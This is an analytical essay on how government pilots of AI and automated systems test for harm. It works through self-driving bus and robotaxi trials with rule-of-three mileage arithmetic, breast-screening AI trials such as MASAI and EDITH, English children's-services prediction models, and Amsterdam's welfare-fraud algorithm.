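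Control over money is a stronger check. Munby said officials who approve digital spending were now looking harder at high-risk uses of AI. The government later gave one example: for AI spending above a threshold, they check that the department complies with a standard for publishing details of its algorithms. That helps outsiders find out that a tool exists but doesn't require anyone to measure its errors. *Six months on, how is the digital roadmap progressing?* (Trendall, 2026) reported that DSIT is also trying out staggered funding for new technologies. This could be a real check if the next payment depended on a safety result.

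The measure of harm can stay the same even if a tool changes every month, which answers defenders who may say that nobody can write a fixed rule for such a tool. The Ministry of Justice could decide in advance how many summaries may omit a threat, and apply that limit to each new version of the software. Developers could still improve everything else by next Friday, as McFadden wanted.

### Who checks the use being piloted

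The division of labour between pilots and regulators works best for diagnostic software, which medical device law clearly covers. It is less reliable for ambient voice technology, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinician's notes. In January 2026, NHS England urged NHS organisations to use a new registry of 19 suppliers and estimated that the tools could save two or three minutes per consultation (*NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care*, 2026). The government added the technology to its list of Exemplars the same month.

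Suppliers certify themselves for the registry. NHS England's notice to them, *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry*, required the NHS checklist and class I medical device status. Class I is the lowest-risk category, and most manufacturers in it declare their own compliance. Suppliers also had to show that their product was beneficial, and could use case studies or reports to do so. By the summer NHS England required device registration only "where applicable", according to *Ambient scribing in the NHS*, a note on the new guidance by the law firm Bird & Bird.

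The hospital or clinic is responsible for safe use. NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* tells buyers that all assurance and decisions belong to the local organisation. *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, a joint letter from NHS England and the medicines and devices regulator, also says that NHS organisations must make sure they deploy the products safely. The main protection against a wrong dose in the notes is a clinician reading the draft before approving it. Defenders say pilots are good at answering questions about real use, such as whether a tired clinician will notice the error.

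Most of the other Exemplars have no equivalent of a device regulator, although data protection law applies when they handle personal information.

| Exemplar | A serious error it could make | Product regulation before use |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diagnostics | Missing a cancer on a scan | Medical device rules |
| Ambient voice technology | Recording the wrong dose | Medical device rules for some products |
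| Probation casework | Omitting a threat from the record | None specific to the tool |
| Tax compliance | Singling out honest taxpayers for investigation | None specific to the tool |
| GOV.UK Chat | Giving wrong advice about a benefit | None specific to the tool |

For the last three, the department that wants the tool also has to find out whether it is safe. It could do so by testing the tool on a large set of past cases before the pilot, or by testing it during the pilot. If it does neither, the claim that somebody else has checked is wrong.

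The Action Plan also raised the possibility of weakening the outside check where one exists. It suggested that if regulators proved too cautious, ministers could consider giving a central body the power to issue "pilot sandbox licences" that override a sector's rules. That body would take on liability for the risks and could begin with a few small-scale uses. Organisers of a pilot under such a licence could no longer rely on the overridden rules for safety evidence, so they would have to collect it themselves.

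## What self-driving vehicle trials could show about safety

It is easier to judge whether a pilot was large enough to detect harm for self-driving vehicles than for other kinds of AI. Governments count road deaths carefully, and the number of deaths per mile among human drivers provides a baseline. One can therefore estimate how far a vehicle would have to drive to demonstrate its safety, and compare that with how far vehicles drove in the publicly funded trials.

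### How many miles a clean record takes

Suppose a vehicle has the same small chance, p, of causing harm on every mile, and that what happens on one mile doesn't affect the next. The chance that it drives n miles without causing any harm is (1 − p)^n. A high value of p would make a clean record very unlikely. By convention, statisticians rule out values that would give such a record less than a 5% chance, so the highest value they can't rule out satisfies

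(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n.

According to the statistical rule of three, if no harm occurs in n independent uses, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm is about 3/n. The rule also gives the approximate size a pilot needs, in miles, users or other units. If a tool harms one user in 1,000, a pilot needs about 3,000 users for a 95% chance that at least one case occurs.

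In 2023, 1.26 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show that it is no deadlier, a self-driving vehicle would have to drive about 240 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.26 per 100 million). If the roads were safer, it would have to drive farther, about 270 million miles at a rate of 1.1 deaths per 100 million. A single death during the trial would also raise the requirement. The upper bound on the vehicle's death rate would then be about 4.7 divided by the miles driven, so it would need about 380 million miles to match the 2023 rate.

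Counting more common harms brings the figure down quickly.

| What the trial counts | Approximate US rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with none |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.26 | 240 million |
| People injured | 75 | 4 million |
| Crashes reported to police | 190 | 1.6 million |

Measures that are easier to collect, such as minor crashes and smooth driving, are also less informative about deaths. A cautious vehicle that brakes without warning might often be hit from behind but rarely kill anyone, while another might drive smoothly for years and then fail to recognise a pedestrian at night. Human drivers also leave many minor crashes unreported, whereas a trial's organisers may record every one, so a self-driving vehicle could appear more dangerous than human drivers even if it is safer.

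Real trials also violate the assumptions behind the rule. Engineers update the software, so miles driven in March may be weak evidence about the version running in September. Organisers choose the route, and driving on a quiet road in daylight is safer than the average mile driven in America. Most importantly, publicly funded trials have usually kept a trained person on board to take over. A clean record then shows that the software is safe with that person supervising, which is a much weaker finding than that it is safe alone.

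### The British programme and the bus across the Forth

Britain's programme began in 2015, when the government set up the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles. By 2022, according to the government, the centre had helped to secure more than £400 million from government and industry for over 90 projects. Some of this money paid for research that did not involve carrying passengers. The government listed £41 million for three pilot services, £32.4 million for four testbeds and £17 million for simulation and modelling. Zenzic, a body that government and industry created to promote the sector, announced that the government had committed another £150 million in 2025.

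Officials had commercial aims as well as safety aims. The UK government's *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* describes safe trials as an essential part of "the path to implementation" and sets out the aim of making Britain the "trialling destination of choice for industry". These aims can be compatible, but a country competing to attract trials has a reason to avoid a reputation for stopping them.

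The best-known British trial was CAVForth, a bus service between Fife and Edinburgh. It cost an estimated £6.1 million, more than two-thirds of it from the UK government, according to the BBC's *'World first' driverless bus service to be dropped*. The government put its own share at £4.5 million. From May 2023, five full-size single-decker buses ran a 14-mile route over the Forth Road Bridge at up to 50 miles per hour in ordinary traffic. Each carried a safety driver, who sat at the wheel and watched the system, and a "captain", who sold tickets and helped passengers.

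Steven Russell, an innovation manager at the operator, Stagecoach, reported in *Stagecoach's ground‑breaking autonomous bus project* (2024) that the buses drove more than 65,000 km, or about 40,000 miles, in autonomous mode in their first four months. Even if they had no crashes, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 75 crashes per million miles, some 40 times the American rate for human drivers. At the same pace, the buses would have needed 13 years to reach 1.6 million miles and almost 2,000 years to reach 240 million. The service ran for 21 months. If it kept up its early pace, it covered about 210,000 miles, and having no crashes over that distance would still be compatible with a crash rate seven times the human one. The American rates are only a rough guide to a Scottish motorway, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large.

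Stagecoach also used an on-board system to track the buses' driving, and found that they drove as smoothly as human drivers on a comparable route. Smoothness has some bearing on safety, because hard braking can throw standing passengers to the floor. Russell did not report how often the safety driver had to take over, which would have been better evidence of how the software might perform alone.

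Much of the published research was about public attitudes. Edinburgh Napier University's *The CAVForth Project* describes its researchers' main task as studying public perceptions of the service and trust in it, and Downey collected survey data on bus passengers' views. Research on other British trials had the same focus. For *Passenger Experiences Onboard the Mi-Link Autonomous Bus Services* (2024), Adeel, Gangoiti and colleagues gave passengers a questionnaire. According to TransportXtra's *Making CAVs acceptable to the public* (2020), the Department for Transport also commissioned a series of studies on public attitudes, including what would make self-driving vehicles more acceptable.

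CAVForth ended on 14 February 2025. Stagecoach said in a statement that passenger numbers had been too low to continue "beyond the project's end" (Halford, 2024, *CAVForth autonomous bus service to end due to low patronage*). The trade magazine routeone later wrote that the trial had ended as planned. These accounts are compatible, since public money was paying for a fixed period and Stagecoach saw no commercial reason to continue afterwards. Neither account includes a safety result. A few weeks later, Stagecoach withdrew from all its self-driving projects to concentrate on ordinary buses (Stonham, 2025, *Blow for autonomous bus plans as Stagecoach pulls out of trials*).

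The newer British trials are not obviously larger. According to Bus-News, an autonomous bus in Cambridge had made more than 2,000 journeys since June 2025, covering about 700 miles of public road, by the time the government chose it for expansion. Even without a crash, 700 miles is too short a distance to rule out an average of one crash every 230 miles. The bus's mileage therefore could not have shown that it was safe, though the service may well deserve the money for other reasons.

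A plan to combine the trials' results is hard to find. The Department for Transport's *Evaluation Programme 2026* (2026) includes a second evaluation of electric scooter trials and one of a cap on bus fares, but doesn't name a self-driving trial among its current projects. A broad entry for the transport work of Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, may cover some self-driving trials. The National Audit Office's *Innovation in transport* (2026) reports that department officials could give only one example of a higher-risk investment they had ended, a project on zero-emission lorries that missed its milestones for commercial adoption. The auditors attributed this to the department taking too few well-managed risks. If so, few projects would have failed, and the lack of other examples wouldn't mean that officials had ignored failures.

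### What two American grant programmes paid for

The American government spread its money among states, cities and universities. In 2018 Congress created a $60 million programme of Automated Driving System Demonstration Grants, and the Department of Transportation chose eight recipients the next year. The department had asked applicants for data to support safety analysis and rulemaking. Its *ADS Demonstration Grants* now lists the programme's aims as testing the safe integration of automated driving systems on the roads, gathering and sharing data, and working with local partners.

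The recipients spent the money on very different things. A team in Virginia worked out eighteen situations in which a self-driving vehicle has to deal with police, fire crews or road authorities, and tried them on a test track and on motorway express lanes. Pennsylvania did something similar for nineteen roadwork layouts. In Iowa, a vehicle drove a 47-mile rural loop, including unpaved roads, while surveys, anxiety ratings and wearable sensors measured its passengers' comfort. Detroit planned a shuttle for older and disabled people, with several months of track testing before anyone could board. A trucking project wrote guides on inspection and insurance, and held roadshows where the public could try the technology.

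The projects in Virginia and Pennsylvania produced details that a regulator could turn into a test. The Department of Transportation links to data portals for four of the eight projects, one of them still marked as in development, and to computer code for two others. That is a useful return on $60 million, but it doesn't include a crash rate. Each team used its own vehicles, routes and measures, so nobody could simply add their miles together.

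A later programme, the Strengthening Mobility and Revolutionizing Transportation (SMART) grants, had the same weakness on a larger scale. The grants, which Congress created in 2021, paid for demonstrations of transport technology from drones to traffic signals. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examined them in *Transportation Demonstration Grants* (2026). The Department of Transportation had announced $289 million for 135 projects, but only two, worth $3.9 million, had as their main technology "coordinated automation", the category closest to self-driving. The audit therefore provides more evidence about how a department learns from pilots than about self-driving vehicles.

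The SMART grants were designed with features of a sound pilot. Recipients had to submit an evaluation plan with measurable goals within 90 days of starting. They began with a small prototype and could apply for a much larger grant only after that. Of the 59 recipients in the first round, 28 applied for the second stage and eight succeeded. The second stage did screen projects, but applicants were competing for limited funds, so a project could be rejected without having failed any test.

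The department had collected reports from the projects but not analysed them for lessons. Officials told GAO that comparing the projects would be difficult because every recipient had set its own goals and measures. All the original staff had left, and the four people running the programme in September 2025 had focused on awarding grants. Only 15 of the first 59 projects had sent in a final report by then, which partly explains the delay. In February 2026 Congress moved the remaining $204.9 million for new projects to other purposes, before anyone had worked out what the existing projects had found.

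### The fall in Columbus

Small trials can still reveal harms that happen often, and one in Columbus, Ohio, did so within weeks. The city had won $40 million in a federal competition in 2016. In February 2020, it began running two electric EasyMile shuttles on a 2.9-mile route through a residential area. On 20 February, a shuttle travelling at 7 miles per hour stopped suddenly, and a passenger fell from a seat to the floor.

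Five days later, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, announced that it had suspended passenger service on 16 EasyMile shuttles in ten states. Shepardson, a Reuters journalist, reported that the shuttles could still drive without passengers. EasyMile took that to mean the regulator considered them safe for other road users.

The Columbus shuttle hadn't hit anything, so a trial that counted only collisions would have recorded no safety problem. EasyMile said the shuttle had made an emergency stop, as programmed. That design protected people outside the shuttle but put passengers at risk. The previous July, a 76-year-old passenger in Utah had already needed medical help after another EasyMile shuttle stopped abruptly. The response was to lower the shuttle's maximum speed and put up signs telling riders to expect sudden stops.

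NHTSA's power to suspend the shuttles came from their unusual legal position. Shuttles of this type have no driver's cab and don't meet federal vehicle safety standards. The shuttles need an exemption and NHTSA's permission to run on a specific route, under conditions that include a speed limit, according to *CASSI Program Development* (Searcy and Good, 2025), a report on similar pilots in North Carolina. NHTSA could therefore halt passenger service in ten states without first proving a defect or waiting for each city to act. It would have had less control over a self-driving system in an ordinary car that met the standards, because such a car doesn't need this permission.

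This was a real power to stop the service, independent of both the city and the supplier. But there is no sign of a rule for when to use it, such as a limit on falls per thousand rides. By May, investigators had traced the sudden stop to a slight deviation in the steering. Smart Columbus (2020), the city's programme, said that adjustments would "reduce – but not entirely prevent" sudden stops, and supported NHTSA's plan to add seat belts and give passengers more instruction. Seat belts are a sensible remedy for falls. But in its statement, the city didn't say how often the shuttles stopped suddenly before or after the adjustments, so the public couldn't tell how large the remaining risk was. The pandemic delayed the shuttles' return to service, and when they resumed that summer, they carried food parcels instead of passengers.

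### The reply that crash statistics were never the aim

Engineers and officials can fairly object to judging the trials by a mileage that nobody expected them to reach. People don't wait for deaths to judge whether a new bridge is safe, either. They would say that the trials existed to find faults, train staff and inform new rules. When the CAVForth service closed, its partners said it had delivered "what was expected from this demonstrator project", including a better understanding of what operators and regulators would need.

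The engineering half of this reply is strong. Suppose a child runs in front of a bus once every 10,000 miles. A road trial would need three million miles to encounter this 300 times. On a test track, engineers can stage the same event 300 times with a dummy. If the bus stops every time, the rule of three implies that it probably fails in no more than 1% of such encounters, which on the road would mean no more than one collision per million miles. A few weeks of track work could provide as much evidence about that danger as 25 years of CAVForth. The staged runs must vary as real encounters do, and the engineers must not have tuned the software on the same runs, but these problems are manageable. The scenarios from Virginia and Pennsylvania are useful because they show what to stage.

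Road trials can reveal dangers that nobody thought to stage on a test track, as happened in Columbus. North Carolina's transport department tried two models of shuttle at four sites between 2020 and 2023. Searcy and Good reported frankly that the shuttles could not steer around an obstacle by themselves, broke down often, and in practice ran at no more than 12 miles per hour. The technology was "not ready to be mainstreamed or scaled". The department could reach that conclusion without crash statistics because the shuttles failed so often that a few weeks at each site exposed the problems. It now expects to look at automation in full-size buses and vans instead.

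CAVForth's engineers relied on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. CAVForth promised that independent experts would audit both its methods and its test results before the buses carried the public. Such an audit can be better evidence than 40,000 uneventful miles. It can also stop a deployment if the organisers need the auditor's approval to proceed. But CAVForth's safety case included the recruitment and training of safety drivers, so it supported running the buses with a driver at the wheel, not the driverless operation that people usually ask about.

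The claim that trials inform policy has weaker support, at least in the United States. In *Pilot project purgatory?*, McAslan and colleagues (2021) assessed pilots in American cities by interviewing planners and analysing documents. They found that the pilots' goals often had little to do with the cities' transport goals, and that cities generally had no long-term view of where self-driving vehicles would fit. Cities put too much weight on benefits unrelated to transport, learned little from one pilot to the next, and did not use the pilots to secure benefits for the public. Although the planners were clearly interested in learning, McAslan and colleagues concluded that the pilots had limited value for answering policy questions and might make it harder for planners to rethink their transport systems.

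Their study did not measure safety, and interviews with planners can't show what engineers or federal regulators learned. It does suggest that trials too small to produce crash rates did not necessarily produce good policy either. That depended on deciding beforehand which rule or plan the trial would inform, which many cities had not done.

Britain has a better claim here because it passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, and the UK government says the new permits for passenger services build on previous trials. The trials probably did help officials see what a permit should cover, but they could do this regardless of what they showed about the safety of a particular bus. By the time the larger trials were running, the government had already committed itself to making deployment legal.

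### Evidence from commercial fleets

The strongest crash evidence comes from a commercial service that states permit but do not pay for. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. By January 2025 its cars had driven 56.7 million miles without a driver. Waymo's researchers compared the cars' crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, and found 85% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. Because the cars had no safety driver, the comparison tested the driving system itself.

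At that point the fleet had covered less than a quarter of the 240 million miles needed to draw a conclusion about deaths, so injuries were the more informative measure. The total reached 127 million miles by September 2025, a pace that would have taken it past 240 million in the autumn of 2026. But the fleet can no longer reach that total without being involved in a fatal crash, because in January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo did nothing to cause that death, but the national rate of 1.26 includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison can't leave it out.

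These results weaken any general claim that self-driving vehicles are too dangerous to deploy. They don't apply to an EasyMile shuttle or a bus in Fife, which use different sensors and software on different roads. They also came from a deployment that was already growing. A regulator who had required 240 million miles of evidence before allowing any driverless taxi would never have got it, because only a large fleet can drive that far. The practical alternative is to let a fleet expand in steps, each small enough to limit the harm but large enough to produce evidence that could justify the next.

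### Britain's driverless pilots in late 2026

Britain now has the legal means to do this. Its older trials rely on a code of practice without statutory force and require a safety driver, as the law firm Burges Salmon explains. Since 15 May 2026, new regulations have allowed an operator to apply for a permit to carry passengers, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*. To run without a safety driver, the operator also needs approval for the vehicle. The transport minister promised Parliament that officials would independently assess, monitor and enforce the safety of these services (Lightwood, 2026, in *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*).

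Uber and Wayve, a British company that makes driving software, launched London's first robotaxi service on 3 September 2026 with a driver ready to intervene, *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (Associated Press, 2026) reports. The cars have private hire licences, which legally require a human driver, and the new driverless permits were still unused, according to *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026). *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year* (Kersley, 2026) attributes the delay to technical problems, infighting at Transport for London and a power struggle in City Hall. The cars still had drivers at the start of November.

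*Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that Transport for London approved up to 15 vehicles for a one-year supervised trial. The trial is commercial, but the same arithmetic applies to publicly funded ones. If each of 15 cars drove 50,000 miles, a busy year for a taxi, the fleet would cover 750,000 miles. If none of them crashed, the upper bound on their crash rate would still be four per million miles, about twice the rate for human drivers in the United States. The interventions could reveal much more, if the companies publish how often the supervising drivers intervene and what would probably have happened if they hadn't.

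Who could act on such figures is still under discussion. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) includes road danger, congestion, accessibility and dealings with the emergency services among the criteria for consenting to driverless services. The committee wants the government to let Transport for London issue and withdraw permits and limit fleet sizes once the full rules arrive in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026). With those powers, Transport for London could hold a fleet at 15 cars until its safety record justified 150, and withdraw its permit if the record got worse.

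## Trials whose tests were fixed in advance

The London committee proposes that a robotaxi fleet's safety record should decide whether the fleet can grow. For that to work, someone has to set the required standard in advance. Researchers in Sweden did this for AI in breast screening, in a randomised trial called Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). The Swedish government, the country's regional cancer centres and a cancer charity funded the trial, and its result could have been unfavourable to the software.

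Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, and radiologists are scarce. In the MASAI trial, according to Lund University, software gave every mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The software also marked suspicious areas on the image. Using one radiologist for low-risk mammograms could save a lot of time, but that radiologist, reassured by the low score, might miss a cancer that a second would have caught.

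### How a non-inferiority trial works

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at worst slightly inferior to the old one. Such a trial starts by assuming that the new method is unacceptably worse, and the researchers need enough evidence to reject that assumption. If the trial is too small, it will usually fail to show that the new method is acceptable. An ordinary trial starts by assuming that the two methods are equally good and looks for evidence of a difference. That is a poor way to look for harm, because a trial that is too small will usually find no difference and the new method will seem safe.

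Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, reported the final result. The test had four steps.

1. The researchers chose a harm to count. Their primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds, or within two years of the last one, after screening has failed to find them. Some interval cancers grow after the mammogram, but radiologists could have caught others.

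2. They set a margin. The rate of interval cancers with AI could be at most 20% higher than the rate with two radiologists.

3. They assigned 105,934 women at random to screening with or without AI, between April 2021 and December 2022.

4. After following the women up, they divided the rate with AI by the rate without it and calculated a 95% confidence interval, the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data. The software would pass only if the whole range lay below 1.20.

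There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The ratio was 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the software passed the test fixed in advance.

The software passed narrowly. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. By a standard approximation, two or three more in the AI group would have pushed the upper limit past 1.20. With 93 in each group, the limit would have been about 1.33, and the software would have failed even though the two methods performed equally well. A trial of 10,000 women with equal results could not have ruled out an interval cancer rate two and a half times as high with AI.

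The margin is a judgement about how much risk is worth taking to save radiologists' time, and statistics can't settle that. At the control group's rate, a 20% increase would mean one extra interval cancer for about every 2,800 women screened. The trial can test whether the software stays within that limit.

### What the Swedish researchers found along the way

The researchers registered MASAI on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database, and their protocol called for three analyses. Interval cancers take up to two years to appear, which is a long time to leave a dangerous system running, so the first analysis covered the cancers found at screening among the first 80,033 women. A sharp fall in detection would have been an early warning. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the increase in detection at this stage was not quite statistically significant, and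 that the researchers presented it as evidence that detection had not declined.

| Analysis | Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early safety | Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Early safety | Women recalled for more tests | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Early safety | Women recalled who had no cancer | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Second | Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Final | Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
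| Final | Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Final | Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), the second analysis, covered the cancers detected and the radiologists' workload, which fell by 44%.

News reports overstated the final result. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported that AI reduces breast cancer diagnoses in the years after screening by 12%. It left out the confidence interval around that estimate (a ratio of 0.88), which runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, correctly describes the 12% fall as non-significant. MASAI showed that the software was unlikely to be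 much worse than a second radiologist at preventing interval cancers. The software may well be better, but the trial did not establish that.

### From a refusal to a larger trial

In Britain, software like this also has to satisfy an outside body. The UK National Screening Committee is responsible for recommending major changes to screening programmes, according to the UK government's *Interim guidance on incorporating artificial intelligence into the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2021). In 2021, the committee commissioned a rapid review of AI for reading mammograms. The committee reported that the review found the evidence "insufficient in quality and quantity" to recommend the technology. Its explanation for the public, *More work to do before we know if AI is safe* (2021), added that humans were still better at spotting possible cancers.

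The refusal was provisional, and the committee's evidence summary, *The use of AI for mammographic image analysis in breast cancer screening*, suggested another review in one to three years. *Guidance on evaluating AI for use in breast screening* (2022) described the evidence the committee would need. One concern was that AI might find cancers that would never have harmed anyone, leading to needless treatment and anxiety. Publishing these requirements in advance is similar to pre-registering a study, because suppliers can't easily claim later that a different kind of evidence should have been enough.

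MASAI only partly resolves that concern. The expert panel points out that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and it takes this as a sign of real benefit. A longer study could check this by counting the cancers found in the next screening round, which should be fewer if AI mostly finds dangerous cancers earlier.

The British trial that followed, Early Detection using Information Technology in Health (EDITH), will look at exactly that. The government's National Institute for Health and Care Research is paying for it. Sian Taylor-Phillips, one of the trial's two scientific contacts, was also first author, with Seedat and colleagues, of *UK National Screening Committee's approach to reviewing evidence on artificial intelligence*, a paper on how the committee judges such evidence.

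The EDITH trial plans to include 660,000 women at about 30 screening centres, according to its entry in the ISRCTN public trial register, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025). Each centre is randomly assigned one AI tool, and each clinic day is randomly assigned one of three ways of reading mammograms. Either two experts read them as usual, AI replaces the second reader, or AI sorts the mammograms so that only the riskier ones get two expert readings. At least one human expert still looks at every image.

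The trial has two primary outcomes. The researchers want AI to find at least one more cancer per 1,000 women, a figure they took from MASAI, and to cause no more than two extra recalls per 1,000. They set the recall limit after consulting patient and public representatives. If the three groups are equal in size, this limit allows up to 440 extra recalls in each AI group. When the software can't read a mammogram, for example because of breast implants, two experts read it as usual, but the researchers still count the woman in the AI group so that leaving out difficult cases doesn't make a tool look better.

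EDITH is larger than MASAI, but its main test is less direct. Interval cancers are a secondary outcome, and the researchers will do their primary analysis before they finish counting them. Ministers could therefore learn that AI finds more cancers before anyone knows whether it misses fewer dangerous ones. The register entry also lists no result that would end the trial early, though the full protocol may.

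The trial has also had momentum behind it. In the Department of Health and Social Care's *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* (2025), ministers presented it that February as part of a plan for "unleashing AI" in health care. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* gave April as the expected start of testing. But the ethics committee did not approve the study until November, and the register gives 1 May 2026 as the date of first enrolment. The trial also aims to develop a way to monitor AI after a "national rollout". Planning for a rollout is sensible, and because the measures and limits were public before the first woman took part, ministers would have trouble changing them unnoticed.

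Most health AI has not had a trial like these. The AI in Health and Care Award, run by the NHS AI Lab, put more than £100 million of public money into AI products. It paid for the thirteen independent evaluations that NHS England described, but many of the funded projects had no baseline, so nobody could show whether their tools did better or worse than earlier care.

### A pass mark for predicting risk to children

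Organisers can sometimes set a strict test without exposing anyone to the tool. What Works for Children's Social Care, a research centre funded by the Department for Education, used three to seven years of records from four English councils to build models that predicted which children's cases would become more serious. The models covered eight outcomes, such as whether a child would need a protection plan within six months of first contact. Clayton, Sanders and colleagues (2021) explain in *Machine learning in children's services* that each prediction concerned a point when a social worker decides whether to intervene.

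The researchers said in advance that a model would succeed if it reached 65% precision, meaning that at least 65% of the children it flagged went on to have the outcome. They considered this threshold too low for actual use but a useful minimum. Every model failed, according to Community Care's *'No evidence' machine learning works well in children's social care, study finds*. On average, the models missed four in five of the children at risk and were wrong about six in ten of those they flagged.

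Suppose a council has 1,000 cases, including 100 children who are at risk. With those error rates, a model would flag 50 children, of whom 20 were at risk and 30 were not. It would miss the other 80 at-risk children. A manager who saw only the 20 correct warnings might think the model was valuable, while a social worker might decide not to visit one of the 80 because the model gave no warning.

The fixed threshold mattered because the researchers built four versions of each model and could otherwise have reported the best one as promising. Some versions used text from social workers' reports, which improved results in some cases and worsened them in others. Michael Sanders, the centre's director, had found a large benefit from text in earlier research and said the new results changed his mind.

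But the centre had no power to stop councils from buying similar software. It asked those already trying such tools to be open about their limits, and Sanders said it was now up to anyone who claimed that theirs worked to publish the results. The Department for Education replied that it expected more councils to use machine learning in the coming years. The study showed that these models, built with good techniques on real council data, fell well short of a low standard, though it did not show that prediction can never work in social care.

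### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud pilot

Amsterdam went further and tried its software on real applicants. When someone in the city applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether the application needs investigation. Investigators can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home, and more than half of their investigations find nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Amsterdam built an algorithm called Smart Check to replace caseworkers in choosing which applications to investigate. The city wanted fewer investigations, more of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups.

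The city first had to define bias, and it chose to compare the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports, shows that another measure would have reversed which group fared worse. The original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones, so by the city's measure it was biased against foreigners. But among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the non-Dutch, so by that measure it treated the Dutch worse. An official who could choose the measure after seeing these figures could have defended the model against a complaint of bias from either group.

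The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also measured bias among its caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The developers adjusted the training data and retested the model, and most of the bias against migrants disappeared.

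In 2023 the city used the adjusted model for several months on nearly 1,600 live applications, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than others. The journalists also found that the model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at choosing whom to flag. openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, reports more favourable results: the model appeared to perform better than the old method, and the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

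The pilot's design helps explain how both accounts could remain plausible. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model replaced the old screening during the pilot, which left no control group. The sample was also small. Suppose men and women each made up half the applicants, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. A rate 22% higher among women would mean about 146 wrongly flagged women and 120 men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twelve.

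The project manager wanted another year of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The city council agreed the following April. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the decision was due to a condition that the city be certain of preventing unwanted discrimination. This was close to a stopping rule, and an elected official had the authority to apply it. But no pilot of this size could provide that certainty. A limit on the difference between groups, with enough applications to test it, would have given the developers a fair test that they could pass or fail.

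The alderman also faced pressures besides the evidence. A council of welfare recipients and their advocates had asked the city to drop the project in March 2022. Shortly before the decision, an outside adviser recommended ending it, and Groot Wassink later acknowledged that other parties would have criticised him for continuing. Stopping the pilot didn't end the bias, because the city went back to using caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased. MASAI handled this problem better by comparing the software with the radiologists, who also miss cancers.

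Dutch organisations have since tried to standardise such tests. TNO's *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026) describes a voluntary guideline that 35 organisations, including the national tax authority, developed for measuring the bias and effectiveness of profiling algorithms.

### Predictive policing in Shreveport

Even a randomised trial can be too weak to give a clear answer. In 2012 the US justice department funded an experiment by the police in Shreveport, Louisiana, who had developed a model to predict where burglaries, thefts and other property crimes would happen. Each month the model mapped the blocks at greatest risk. RAND, a non-profit research organisation, evaluated the experiment.

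The researchers matched six police districts in pairs and randomly chose one from each pair to get predictive maps. The other three used ordinary maps of recent crimes. Both groups had money for extra patrols, so the trial compared two ways of choosing where to send officers. This was a good design, because adding predictive maps and patrols together would have left it unclear which had worked.

RAND found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with predictive maps. But the trial had only three pairs of districts, so even if the maps were useless, the districts using them would do better in all three pairs one time in eight by chance. The monthly crime counts added some information, but they were low and varied widely, so RAND couldn't tell whether the maps were useless or the trial was too small to show their value.

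The police also departed from the plan. Commanders were supposed to meet every month to agree on a common strategy, but they never did. Two of the districts with predictive maps shared a command and together used 4,062 officer hours. The third used 1,172 and concentrated on drugs and truancy. Monthly effort fell by more than 60% during the experiment.

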